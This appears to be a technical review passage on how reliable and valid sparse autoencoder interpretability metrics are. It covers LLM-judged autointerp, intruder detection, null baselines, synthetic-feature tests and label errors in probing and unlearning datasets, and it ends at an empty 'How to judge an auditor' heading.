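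Puri and colleagues also compared explainers, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Average purity was 0.35 for descriptions by Llama 1B, 0.70 for those by Llama 70B and GPT-4o-mini, and 0.73 for those by GPT-4o. Clarity, which tests whether a latent responds to texts that the grader writes from the description, was 0.54 for Llama 70B, 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.61 for GPT-4o. Part of GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama 70B in clarity could come from grading its own descriptions. The prompt mattered about as much as the model, since giving the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61.

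### High scores without reading the explanation

Chen's October 2026 study relies mostly on older scorers and did not test a current closed language model at simulation. It analyzed fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their explanations. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive texts) of 0.864, and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.812. On a separate set of 50 latents, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.841 and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.858, so the newer version wasn't clearly better.

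A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979 on the 500 latents. Most of the active texts are 17 tokens long and have the latent's strongest activation exactly in the middle, so their middle token is nearly always marked. The middle token is almost never marked in the inactive texts.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in inactive texts were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880. But another rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

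A poor explanation could get a high score if the scorer used these patterns. Chen found no sign that the scorers relied on the middle token, but only 16 texts per scorer could have revealed this. It is unclear whether they used the number of marks. SAEBench avoids both shortcuts because its scoring texts have no marks.

Giving a scorer an explanation of a different latent tests whether it uses the explanation. Chen ran this test for simulation, using texts cut at random positions. Jev's average correlation with the real activations fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Both models therefore depended on the explanation, though Jev used it more successfully.

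The scoring formula can also change which scorer looks better. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.197 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for the GPT-4 predictions that OpenAI published in 2023. With rank correlation, GPT-4 scored higher, at 0.083 compared with 0.074 for Jev.

### How well scores agree with people

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well an explanation fitted a text and the tokens on which the latent was active. The ratings covered 81 latents and 700 texts. They had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores, which are the type SAEBench uses. This is moderate agreement, and 81 latents are too few to say much about the differences between the three methods.

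A person and a model may also disagree because the explanation is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed this source of disagreement. (The version at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations has "generating" added to the title.) In their main method, intruder detection, people and models do the same task:

1. Pick one tenth of the latent's activation range, from weak to strong, and take four texts from it.
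2. Add a fifth text, the intruder, which doesn't activate the latent.
3. Mark the active tokens in the four texts, and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.
4. Ask the person or model which text is the intruder.
5. Repeat with new sets of texts. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 20%.

Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves, using latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 latents, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the strongest activations.

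| Grader | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

Claude's correlation with the human scores is probably close to the highest possible, because the people saw only 10 to 20 sets per latent. For a latent they got right 65% of the time, 15 sets give a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/15), or 0.12. Based on the spread of scores that Paulo and Belrose report, this much noise would limit the correlation to about 0.9 even if Claude and the people were equally good at every latent. But the people found most latents easier than Claude did, so Claude's scores are better for ranking latents than for estimating how many a person would understand.

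Two people also graded 40 latents each, seeing only three to five sets per latent, and their scores correlated at 0.87. If they had seen different sets, noise alone should have kept the correlation to roughly 0.6, so they probably graded the same sets. In that case, the 0.87 mostly shows that they agreed about particular texts.

Detection scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the human intruder scores, while fuzzing scores had 0.69. Part of this difference may arise because fuzzing and intruder detection both mark tokens, while detection does not. The marks could also reveal the intruder, because active tokens often come in a row and random marks are usually scattered. A grader might therefore find the intruder without understanding the latent. Running the test on an SAE with random weights would help show how often this happens.

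### What skipping the explanation removes

Intruder detection removes two sources of variation, the choice of explainer and the wording of the explanation. In van der Ben and colleagues' analysis, these two sources accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in detection scores, and most of the rest came from the choice of texts. If intruder scores vary in a similar way, most of the variation would remain.

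The larger number of texts probably helps more. With 100 sets per latent, the standard error of a model's intruder score is at most 0.05. SAEBench's 14 texts would give a standard error of up to 0.13 if the scorer's errors were independent. Paulo and Belrose don't report how much intruder scores change between repeated draws, so the overall gain in repeatability is unknown.

The choice of grader still matters a lot. Llama 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, so it would make nearly every latent look uninterpretable. Models can also be biased. In one variation, all five texts activated the latent, but the intruder did so at a different strength. Llama 70B found a weak intruder among the strongest texts 51% of the time, but found a strong intruder among weak texts only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

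### Scoring without a judge

Paulo and Belrose's second method needs only a small embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. It tests whether a new active text is closer, on average, to other active texts than to inactive ones. For example, if its average cosine similarity is 0.42 to the active texts and 0.35 to the inactive ones, the difference of 0.07 counts in the latent's favor. The method is fast, but most of its scores were close to chance, and they correlated with human intruder scores at only 0.48. The embedding model probably can't use the marks, so it compares whole texts and misses latents that depend on a single word.

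*CE-Bench* (2025) uses 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories written by GPT-4. It runs the SAE on both stories and calculates its scores from the latents' activations, including how they differ between the two. No language model writes or grades explanations during the evaluation, so retiring a grading model or misreading its reply can't change the result.

*CE-Bench* describes its scores as deterministic and reports that they agree closely with SAEBench's rankings across different SAE designs, sizes and layers. Deterministic scoring eliminates noise from rerunning the benchmark with a new seed, but using another 5,000 stories or retraining the SAEs could change the ranking. The stories also cover a narrow range of text and may favor SAEs that pick up GPT-4's style. The paper recommends the benchmark as a quick filter during development and suggests reporting other metrics as well.

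### Published explanations as the answer key

Researchers can also grade an explanation by comparing it with a human expert's published one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this on circuits (groups of model components that work together on a task), not on SAE latents. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, ran experiments and described what each component did, and GPT-5 matched each description to one from the original paper. The agent did fairly well on six published circuits, but Haklay and colleagues found two reasons to distrust the results.

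The expert description used for grading may be wrong or may cover only part of what a component does. One paper had labelled a component of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", which attends mainly to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label has some basis, but a grader that relied on it would mark a more accurate description as wrong.

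The second is that the model may have memorized the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one well-known circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the exact components and their roles. GPT-5, the grader, also recalled the circuit. This was easy to miss in the agent's normal work because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly used different terms from the paper, and still made mistakes.

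To test whether the agent was relying on memory, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share passed about 70%, then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain its performance. The steady accuracy below 70% could have come from remembering the answer or from finding the real pattern despite the noise.

Memorization is probably a smaller problem for SAEBench's autointerp score. The scoring prompt contains a description and some texts but doesn't identify the latent, and the correct answers come from the SAE's activations instead of a published explanation. The risk is greater for tests such as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which compares AI agents with an expert reference from Neuronpedia. The expert scored 85.6 overall, and the highest-scoring agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored within a point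 of Kimi K3. With three runs each and standard deviations of up to 2.2, these differences are too small to rank the three agents.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so a good grouping puts interchangeable components together. On four of five circuits, groupings that did better on this test tended to match the experts' groupings more closely, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74, but on the fifth the correlation was 0.03.

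## Whether a repeatable score tracks quality

A score can repeat perfectly without measuring quality. Suppose a benchmark scored each SAE by the number of letters in the name of its design. Matryoshka would get 10, BatchTopK 9 and TopK 4, with no reseed noise or training-seed noise, and Matryoshka would win every comparison. The score would be reliable, because it repeats, but not valid, because it doesn't measure how well an SAE represents the language model's features.

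Researchers have tested the validity of SAE metrics in two ways. One is to see how high the metrics score null baselines, which are deliberately meaningless SAEs or language models. The other is to train SAEs on artificial data with known features and check whether better SAEs score higher.

### Shuffling the decoder

Chanin took the smaller Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. He also built a random SAE of the same size, with a threshold that gave it nearly the same L0 (124.5, compared with 124.7). These are the averages and standard deviations over three evaluations of each SAE, all in his reduced setup:

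| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
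| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |

Probing and autointerp use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, so they can't detect damage to the decoder. SCR, TPP and RAVEL change latents and pass the result back through the decoder. Suppose a latent has a value of 2 on French text and its decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8). Switching it off removes (1.2, 1.6) from the model's activation. After the shuffle, the latent still has a value of 2, but its direction might be (1, 0). Switching it off would then remove (2, 0), which has little to do with French.

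The shuffled SAE's RAVEL score falls well below 0.5, which is roughly what an edit with no effect should score (the average of 0 for cause and 1 for isolation). This is probably because RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error. The language model receives only the shuffled SAE's output, which damages the attributes the edit should preserve.

The drop in TPP is less certain than Chanin suggests when he describes all three drops as well outside the noise. It is about 2.4 times its standard error, and with three runs per SAE it would have to be about 2.8 times to be statistically significant.

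The random SAE scores lower than the original on every metric, but a reader who saw only its sparse probing accuracy of 0.744 could take it for a weak but meaningful SAE. If guessing scores 0.50, the random SAE's margin over guessing is about two thirds of the original's. The probe can choose from about 16,000 random latents, and some of them will correlate with almost any concept.

### SAEs with random parts

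Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used stronger baselines. They trained SAEs normally except for one part, which they kept random or nearly random:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
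- Frozen encoder: the encoder's directions stay random, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.

The main experiments used 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL. The interpretability test had equal numbers of active and inactive texts, so guessing would score 0.50.

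These figures take the best baseline for each metric. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, as the results for BatchTopK (averaged over three seeds) show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
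| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests, across three layers of two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. They nevertheless say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. With three seeds per SAE, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons.

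The baselines also differ in how much they can learn. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, and probing and autointerp use only these activations. The frozen encoder is therefore the more informative null baseline for these metrics. It did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

A soft-frozen decoder can align with features much better than a random one. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can still reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start, while the best match among the same number of purely random directions would be about 0.10. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with any starting direction, but a latent can be useful without pointing that precisely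 at a feature.

The results under stricter limits are harder to explain away. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent's component in a new direction can be at most about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. RAVEL's mask can copy many latents at once, so it may combine many poorly aligned directions into one good edit. A high RAVEL score is therefore weak evidence that individual latents match features.

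The editing results on layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B are less informative. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 there, barely above the 0.5 expected from an edit that does nothing, which is part of why the baselines came close to them.

Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that much of an SAE's performance comes from an encoder that picks good combinations from a large set of nearly random directions. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to their starting values. For new designs, they recommend training all three baselines on the same data, with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each metric instead of a single pass or fail.

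### SAEs on untrained language models

Another kind of null baseline trains the SAE as usual, but on a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs on trained Pythia models with SAEs on randomized copies. The autointerp scores were similar in many settings. On the largest model tested, Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

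The current version of the paper qualifies this result, reporting that the gap was wider in small models. It also cites two studies in which trained and random models differed more clearly, one by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer transformer and the other on models that play chess.

A random transformer also has some structure. It turns the same word into the same starting vector every time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. One latent from an untrained model was active on "papers" and another on "trainers", and both are easy to explain. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. So the scores on random models may reflect real but simple patterns in the text, but they don't show that the language model learned anything.

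A measure of how many different tokens activate a latent did separate the models. If $p_i$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $i$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A latent active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and high autointerp scores. In random models, entropy generally stayed low, and latents that responded to more tokens had lower scores. Reporting entropy next to the autointerp score would help distinguish latents for broader concepts from latents for single words, although entropy doesn't measure abstraction directly.

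### Tests with known features

Null baselines can show that a metric gives high scores to meaningless SAEs, but researchers need to know the true features to test whether the metric ranks good SAEs correctly.

Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well while recovering almost none of the features, at least when features far outnumber dimensions.

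Chanin tested the benchmark metrics with *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of the features, 10,880 form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, much as a text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. A few features are common and most are rare, and about 34 are active at a time.

He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each: five designs at seven levels of L0 from 15 to 45. He then measured their true quality in two ways:

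- MCC measures how closely the latents' directions match the true features. It is the same calculation as PW-MCC, with the true features in place of a second SAE.
- F1 measures whether latents are active at the right times. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

An SAE can do well at detecting when a feature is present but poorly at recovering the feature's direction, or the reverse. For example, if a feature is present in 100 samples and its latent is active in 160, including 80 of those 100, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.62, but the latent's direction could still match the feature's almost perfectly.

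Chanin imitated sparse probing by asking whether a feature, or a combination of features, was active. He used groups of four sibling features for TPP and pairs of features from different trees for SCR. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and true quality across the 35 SAEs. The probing rows are for single features that an SAE of this size should be able to learn.

| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
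|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, k = 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 100 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

Across 35 independent SAEs, a metric unrelated to quality would have a correlation above 0.33 or below −0.33 about 5% of the time. Sparse probing clearly tracks MCC. It tracks MCC less closely at k = 16 because the task becomes too easy. Almost every SAE has more than 99% accuracy at that setting, although their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. On harder tasks that combine a feature the SAE can learn with one it can't, the correlation at k = 16 is 0.82.

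When N, the number of latents switched off, is large, SCR ranks SAEs wrongly, giving lower scores to those that are better on both measures of quality. Even at N = 10, where SCR correlates well with MCC, an SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin doesn't explain this. A plausible reason is that the SAE built from the true features has one latent for the misleading feature, so switching off ten also removes nine that do other jobs. The larger N is, the more this would harm an SAE that keeps its features separate.

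TPP's correlation with MCC is near zero at N = 10 and improves at larger N, but its correlation with F1 is negative at every N. L0 could explain this, because as more latents become active, MCC stays level or rises slightly while F1 falls for most designs. A metric that rose with L0 would therefore tend to correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, as TPP does at N = 100 and 500. When the test uses rare features that SAEs of this size shouldn't be able to learn, TPP's correlation with MCC should be close to zero, but it is 0.42 to 0.75.

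### Changing the batch size and the artificial data

Chanin also varied the batch size that SCR uses to train its classifiers. The correlation with MCC at N = 10 was 0.72 with batches of 8, 0.79 with the default of 16, 0.70 with 32, and 0.54 with 64. This panel included the perfect SAE and three broken ones, and he used a single set of random tasks.

Other tasks could have ranked the batch sizes differently. On the same panel at the default batch size, the average correlation over three sets of tasks was 0.64, so the other two sets must have averaged about 0.57, close to the result for batches of 64. The choice of tasks can therefore matter as much as the batch size, and the sweep is only weak evidence that 16 is the best setting.

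He then varied the artificial data. The correlation between SCR and MCC among trained SAEs was 0.90 when the strength of features varied more, 0.30 when features were active half as often, and −0.10 when they were active 1.5 times as often. He considers these differences far too large to come from the random choice of tasks. But each version had only five trained SAEs, so these correlations are very imprecise. By the usual approximation, the gap between 0.90 and −0.10 is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

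TPP did better in the same experiments. With features that the SAEs should be able to learn, its correlation with MCC at N = 10 was between 0.65 and 0.77 on all three versions. But the nine SAEs included the perfect one and three broken ones, so a metric could correlate well with MCC just by telling working SAEs from broken ones.

### Scores that fall during training

More training should generally improve an SAE, so a quality score that falls as training goes on is suspicious. Chanin fitted straight lines to the scores of his four very different SAEs. These are the changes per billion tokens for two of them:

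| Metric and SAE | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, BatchTopK (K = 50) | +0.039 | +0.010 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| TPP, Matryoshka (K = 50) | +0.037 | +0.025 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| SCR, BatchTopK (K = 50) | −0.040 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| SCR, Matryoshka (K = 50) | −0.009 | +0.005 | −0.025 | −0.066 |

With more training, TPP fell for all four SAEs at N = 50 and above but rose for all of them at N = 10 and below. The paper's general claim that TPP gets worse with training therefore doesn't hold at the setting Chanin treats as standard. SCR at N = 10 fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. For the one in the table, the fitted line drops by about 0.09 between 100 million and 1.5 billion tokens, roughly ten times the reseed noise on comparable SAEs.

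Chanin writes that the declines at N = 500 imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. His data don't show this, because the fitted lines start at 100 million tokens, so the declines are between partly trained and fully trained SAEs. At N = 10, his random SAE scored about zero on SCR.

The fall in SCR and TPP scores at large N more likely reflects a fault in the metrics than a real change in the autoencoder. If training split a concept across more latents, switching off a fixed number of them would remove less of it, and the scores would fall. But sae-probes scores rose during training, even with a single latent, which would be surprising if concepts were becoming more scattered.

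### How strong the case against SCR and TPP is

Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP. The evidence is strongest against SCR at N = 50 and above, where the score falls during training on a real language model and correlates negatively with quality on artificial data. TPP at large N also falls during training, and it may partly measure L0.

The evidence is more mixed at N = 10. TPP is very noisy relative to its small average score and doesn't track MCC on the main artificial dataset, but it does rise with training. SCR tracks MCC about as well as sparse probing with one latent does. SCR's main weakness is that it depends heavily on the training seed, which makes it a poor way to choose between similar SAEs.

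Dropping both metrics would leave RAVEL as the only test in Chanin's audit, apart from reconstruction, that involves the decoder, and SAEBench has RAVEL data only for Gemma-2-2B. On other language models, researchers would have no test of whether switching off a latent has the intended effect, although SAE users often rely on that effect. A reasonable compromise is to keep SCR at small N to detect badly broken SAEs, but not to rank good ones.

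The results on artificial data may not carry over to language models. *SynthSAEBench* assumes that every feature is a single direction, which may be false for some concepts, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate. The artificial data do reproduce some familiar patterns. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite poor reconstruction, and SAE latents detect features less accurately than classifiers trained directly on the activations (an F1 of about 0.88 at best, compared with 0.97). These similarities make the data reasonable for testing SAE designs, but they don't show that SCR or TPP would behave the same way on real text.

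Chanin's artificial tasks also differ from SAEBench's in that they use single activations, while SAEBench averages each latent over the tokens of a text. His probing tasks aren't the 113 datasets of sae-probes, so they support that benchmark only indirectly. He couldn't test Autointerp or RAVEL this way because they need real language.

### Metrics that pass a null test

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for metrics that separate trained SAEs from meaningless ones. They used the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and photographs that people had labelled with bird attributes or the objects in a scene.

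Their MATCHScore measures how well latents, alone or in combination, reproduce these labels. Suppose images 1 to 4 show a striped belly. Latent A is active on images 1 and 2, latent B on 3 and 4, and latent C on 1, 2, 3 and 5. The best single latent is C, with an F1 of 0.75. The combined method weights precision more heavily, so it picks A first. It then adds B to cover the remaining images, which brings F1 to 1.

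A latent could match a label only because the attribute tends to appear with something else, such as a certain background. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. In one pair, a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted. The latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. Their TAPAScore is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

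where each Δ is the share of pairs in which the matched group of latents switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. If the latents for the added attribute switch on in 50% of pairs and off in 5%, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.45. If those for the removed attribute switch on in 10% and off in 40%, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30, and the score is 0.75.

One study compared trained SAEs with two baselines, an untrained SAE and random activations. On CLIP, MATCHScore was clearly lower for both baselines than for the trained SAEs, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. Three older metrics were worse at distinguishing trained SAEs from the baselines. The monosemanticity score, which measures whether a latent responds to similar images, barely changed. A score based on predicting attributes from latents made the distinction on the scene dataset but not on the bird dataset. A third score, which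 measures whether similar images remain neighbors, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

Raw scores may not be comparable across SAE sizes even when a metric passes the test. An untrained SAE's MATCHScore rises with its size, because more latents produce more accidental matches. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. If SAEs with 512 and 4,096 latents scored 0.40 and 0.45, and untrained versions scored 0.15 and 0.25, the smaller SAE would have the higher corrected score, 0.25 compared with 0.20. The same correction would be useful for sparse probing, where random latents also score well.

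The two scores can still disagree. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the corrected MATCHScore kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the extra matches in larger SAEs were probably coincidences that didn't hold when the image was changed. Both scores also depend on the quality of the human labels, and about 10% of the edited bird pairs may still contain errors.

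The study tested only easy nulls. It did not test SAEs with one frozen part or language models. MATCHScore and TAPAScore use only the latents' activations, so shuffling the decoder would not change either score.

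## Flawed test items, and how well models detect them

MATCHScore and most of SAEBench's metrics depend on human labels. When a label is wrong, an SAE that represents the concept correctly loses points, and repeating the evaluation with a new seed won't reveal the problem. An item with a correct label can also be flawed, for example if punctuation gives the answer away.

Checking every item by hand would take a long time. The 113 sae-probes datasets, collected for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), have an average of 1,945 test texts each, or about 220,000 in all. Language models could check them instead, if they are good enough at telling flawed items from sound ones.

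### Wrong and misleading labels in probing data

Kantamneni and colleagues looked closely at two of their datasets and found problems in both. One is CoLA, a set of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In an SAE with about a million latents, they found a latent that is active on ungrammatical text. It was also active on some sentences labeled "grammatical", many of which looked ungrammatical. To estimate how common such errors are, they had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B judge 1,000 random sentences. The models' majority vote differed from the published label for 25% of the sentences. In a similar check by CoLA's creators, native English speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels.

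The 25% is a rate of disagreement, and the three models may be wrong about some of these sentences. The disagreements also don't seem to be random label errors. If a random quarter of the labels were wrong, even a perfect classifier would get an AUC of at most 0.75 on the published labels, but this single latent got 0.76. Either many of the disputed labels are right, or the errors follow some pattern.

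The other dataset labels each text as written by a person or by ChatGPT. These labels may all be correct, but one latent that is mostly active on periods and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts usually end in a period, while the human texts more often end in a space, and the classifiers use only the last token. An SAE with a clean latent for periods would therefore score well on this dataset without representing anything about AI writing.

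Ordinary logistic regression on the activations also revealed both problems, so an SAE isn't needed to find them. Kantamneni and colleagues picked these two datasets because their top latents looked interesting, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the 113 datasets have problems.

### Texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the latent

Autointerp takes its labels from the SAE's own activations, so a label can hardly be wrong, but a sound item can still look mislabelled. The latent from the absorption example detects words that start with S but stays off on "short". If the explanation is "words that start with S" and a test text contains "short", the scorer will predict that the latent is active and lose a point. An auditor who saw only the explanation and the text would probably report a labelling error. The lost point actually reflects a real fault in the SAE, so deleting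 the item would hide the absorption.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) checked by hand cases where a latent had missed a sentence, judging whether the explanation matched the latent's strongest examples and whether the sentence contained the concept. Some latents were also active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence without the concept. An explanation that fits the strongest examples can therefore be a poor guide to when the latent is active on other text.

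Errors in the answer key are a bigger concern when a benchmark uses published explanations as the key. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) includes a human review of 100 explanations that a language model judge had scored 0. Poor reference explanations accounted for 43.5% of the zeros and mistakes by the judge for 11%. In 18%, the latents were active too rarely to describe well, and only about 27% were plain errors by the model under test. Because the reviewers looked only at zeros, these percentages don't measure how common poor references are overall.

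### The questions behind the unlearning score

SAEBench's unlearning test, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, tries many ways of suppressing latents and measures accuracy on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. It keeps the settings that leave accuracy above 0.99 on four unrelated subjects (high school US history, geography, college computer science and human aging) from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The score is the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among those settings.

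Gemma-2-2B is too small to answer 99% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, so the 99% limit must apply to questions it gets right before the edit. Selecting questions this way removes most of those with a wrong answer key, because a model that knows the right answer is marked wrong on them, but it keeps questions whose answers are easy to guess.

Many WMDP-bio questions are easy to guess. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the source of SAEBench's method, reports that the longest answer is correct in 42% of the questions, and that answers such as "All of the above" are usually correct. An older Gemma model, gemma-2b-it, got 172 questions right under all 24 orderings of the answers. It got 39 of these right under every ordering without seeing the question.

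This limits how low an unlearning score can go. A model that lost all the relevant biology knowledge but kept its shortcuts on the 39 questions would guess at random on the other 133. It would still get about 72 of the 172 right, or 42%, instead of the 25% expected from guessing on all of them. An edit could also lower the score by disrupting the preference for "All of the above", without removing any biology knowledge.

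*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three larger models only the answer choices, and all three answered the same 405 questions correctly, 31.8% of the set. It released the other 868 as a more robust version. Some of the 405 may be acceptable questions, since a model that knows biology can sometimes infer the question from the choices.

Wrong answer keys are probably a smaller problem in MMLU. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports an error rate of 6.49% from a manual recheck, as cited in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026). But quality varies by subject. The world religions questions are almost all correct, while the European history questions have problems with unclear answer options, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for the four subjects in SAEBench.

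A model can help find patterns like these. In a small test in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 examined questions from WMDP-Cyber, a related set that SAEBench doesn't use, to find what distinguished those on which unlearning was easy to reverse. It suggested that their correct answers were often the most detailed option. The longest option was correct for 11 of these 21 questions and for 1 of the 7 others, though a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

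### Planted errors and accidental ones

Fuzzing resembles an audit, because the scorer has to notice when someone has deliberately marked the wrong tokens. Paulo and colleagues found a median score of 0.76 in their tests, and van der Ben and colleagues found low ICCs, but both results are weak evidence about how well models find accidental flaws.

The scorer relies on an explanation, so a low score may result from a poor explanation. Fuzzing also inserts many errors deliberately, whereas accidental errors may be rare and tend to be plausible enough that the benchmark's creators missed them. The intraclass correlations don't show whether a scorer would flag the same text both times if given it twice.

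Another weakness of tests with planted errors is that a second defect can keep models from reporting the planted one. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted one rule violation in each task and checked whether two models, deepseek-v4-pro and glm-5, reported it. When a second defect was present, the share of planted violations they reported fell from 0.93 to 0.30 for deepseek-v4-pro and from 0.78 to 0.32 for glm-5 on trading tasks. The models often reported the other defect instead. The audit test itself contained flawed items, because the first version of its answer key omitted that defect and these reports were counted as false alarms.

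In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on what was wrong. For some datasets, they prompted models to introduce flaws, which experts then reviewed. For others, they selected solutions that were hard to judge. On some of these tasks, experts were better than the best models tested.

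### How to judge an auditor

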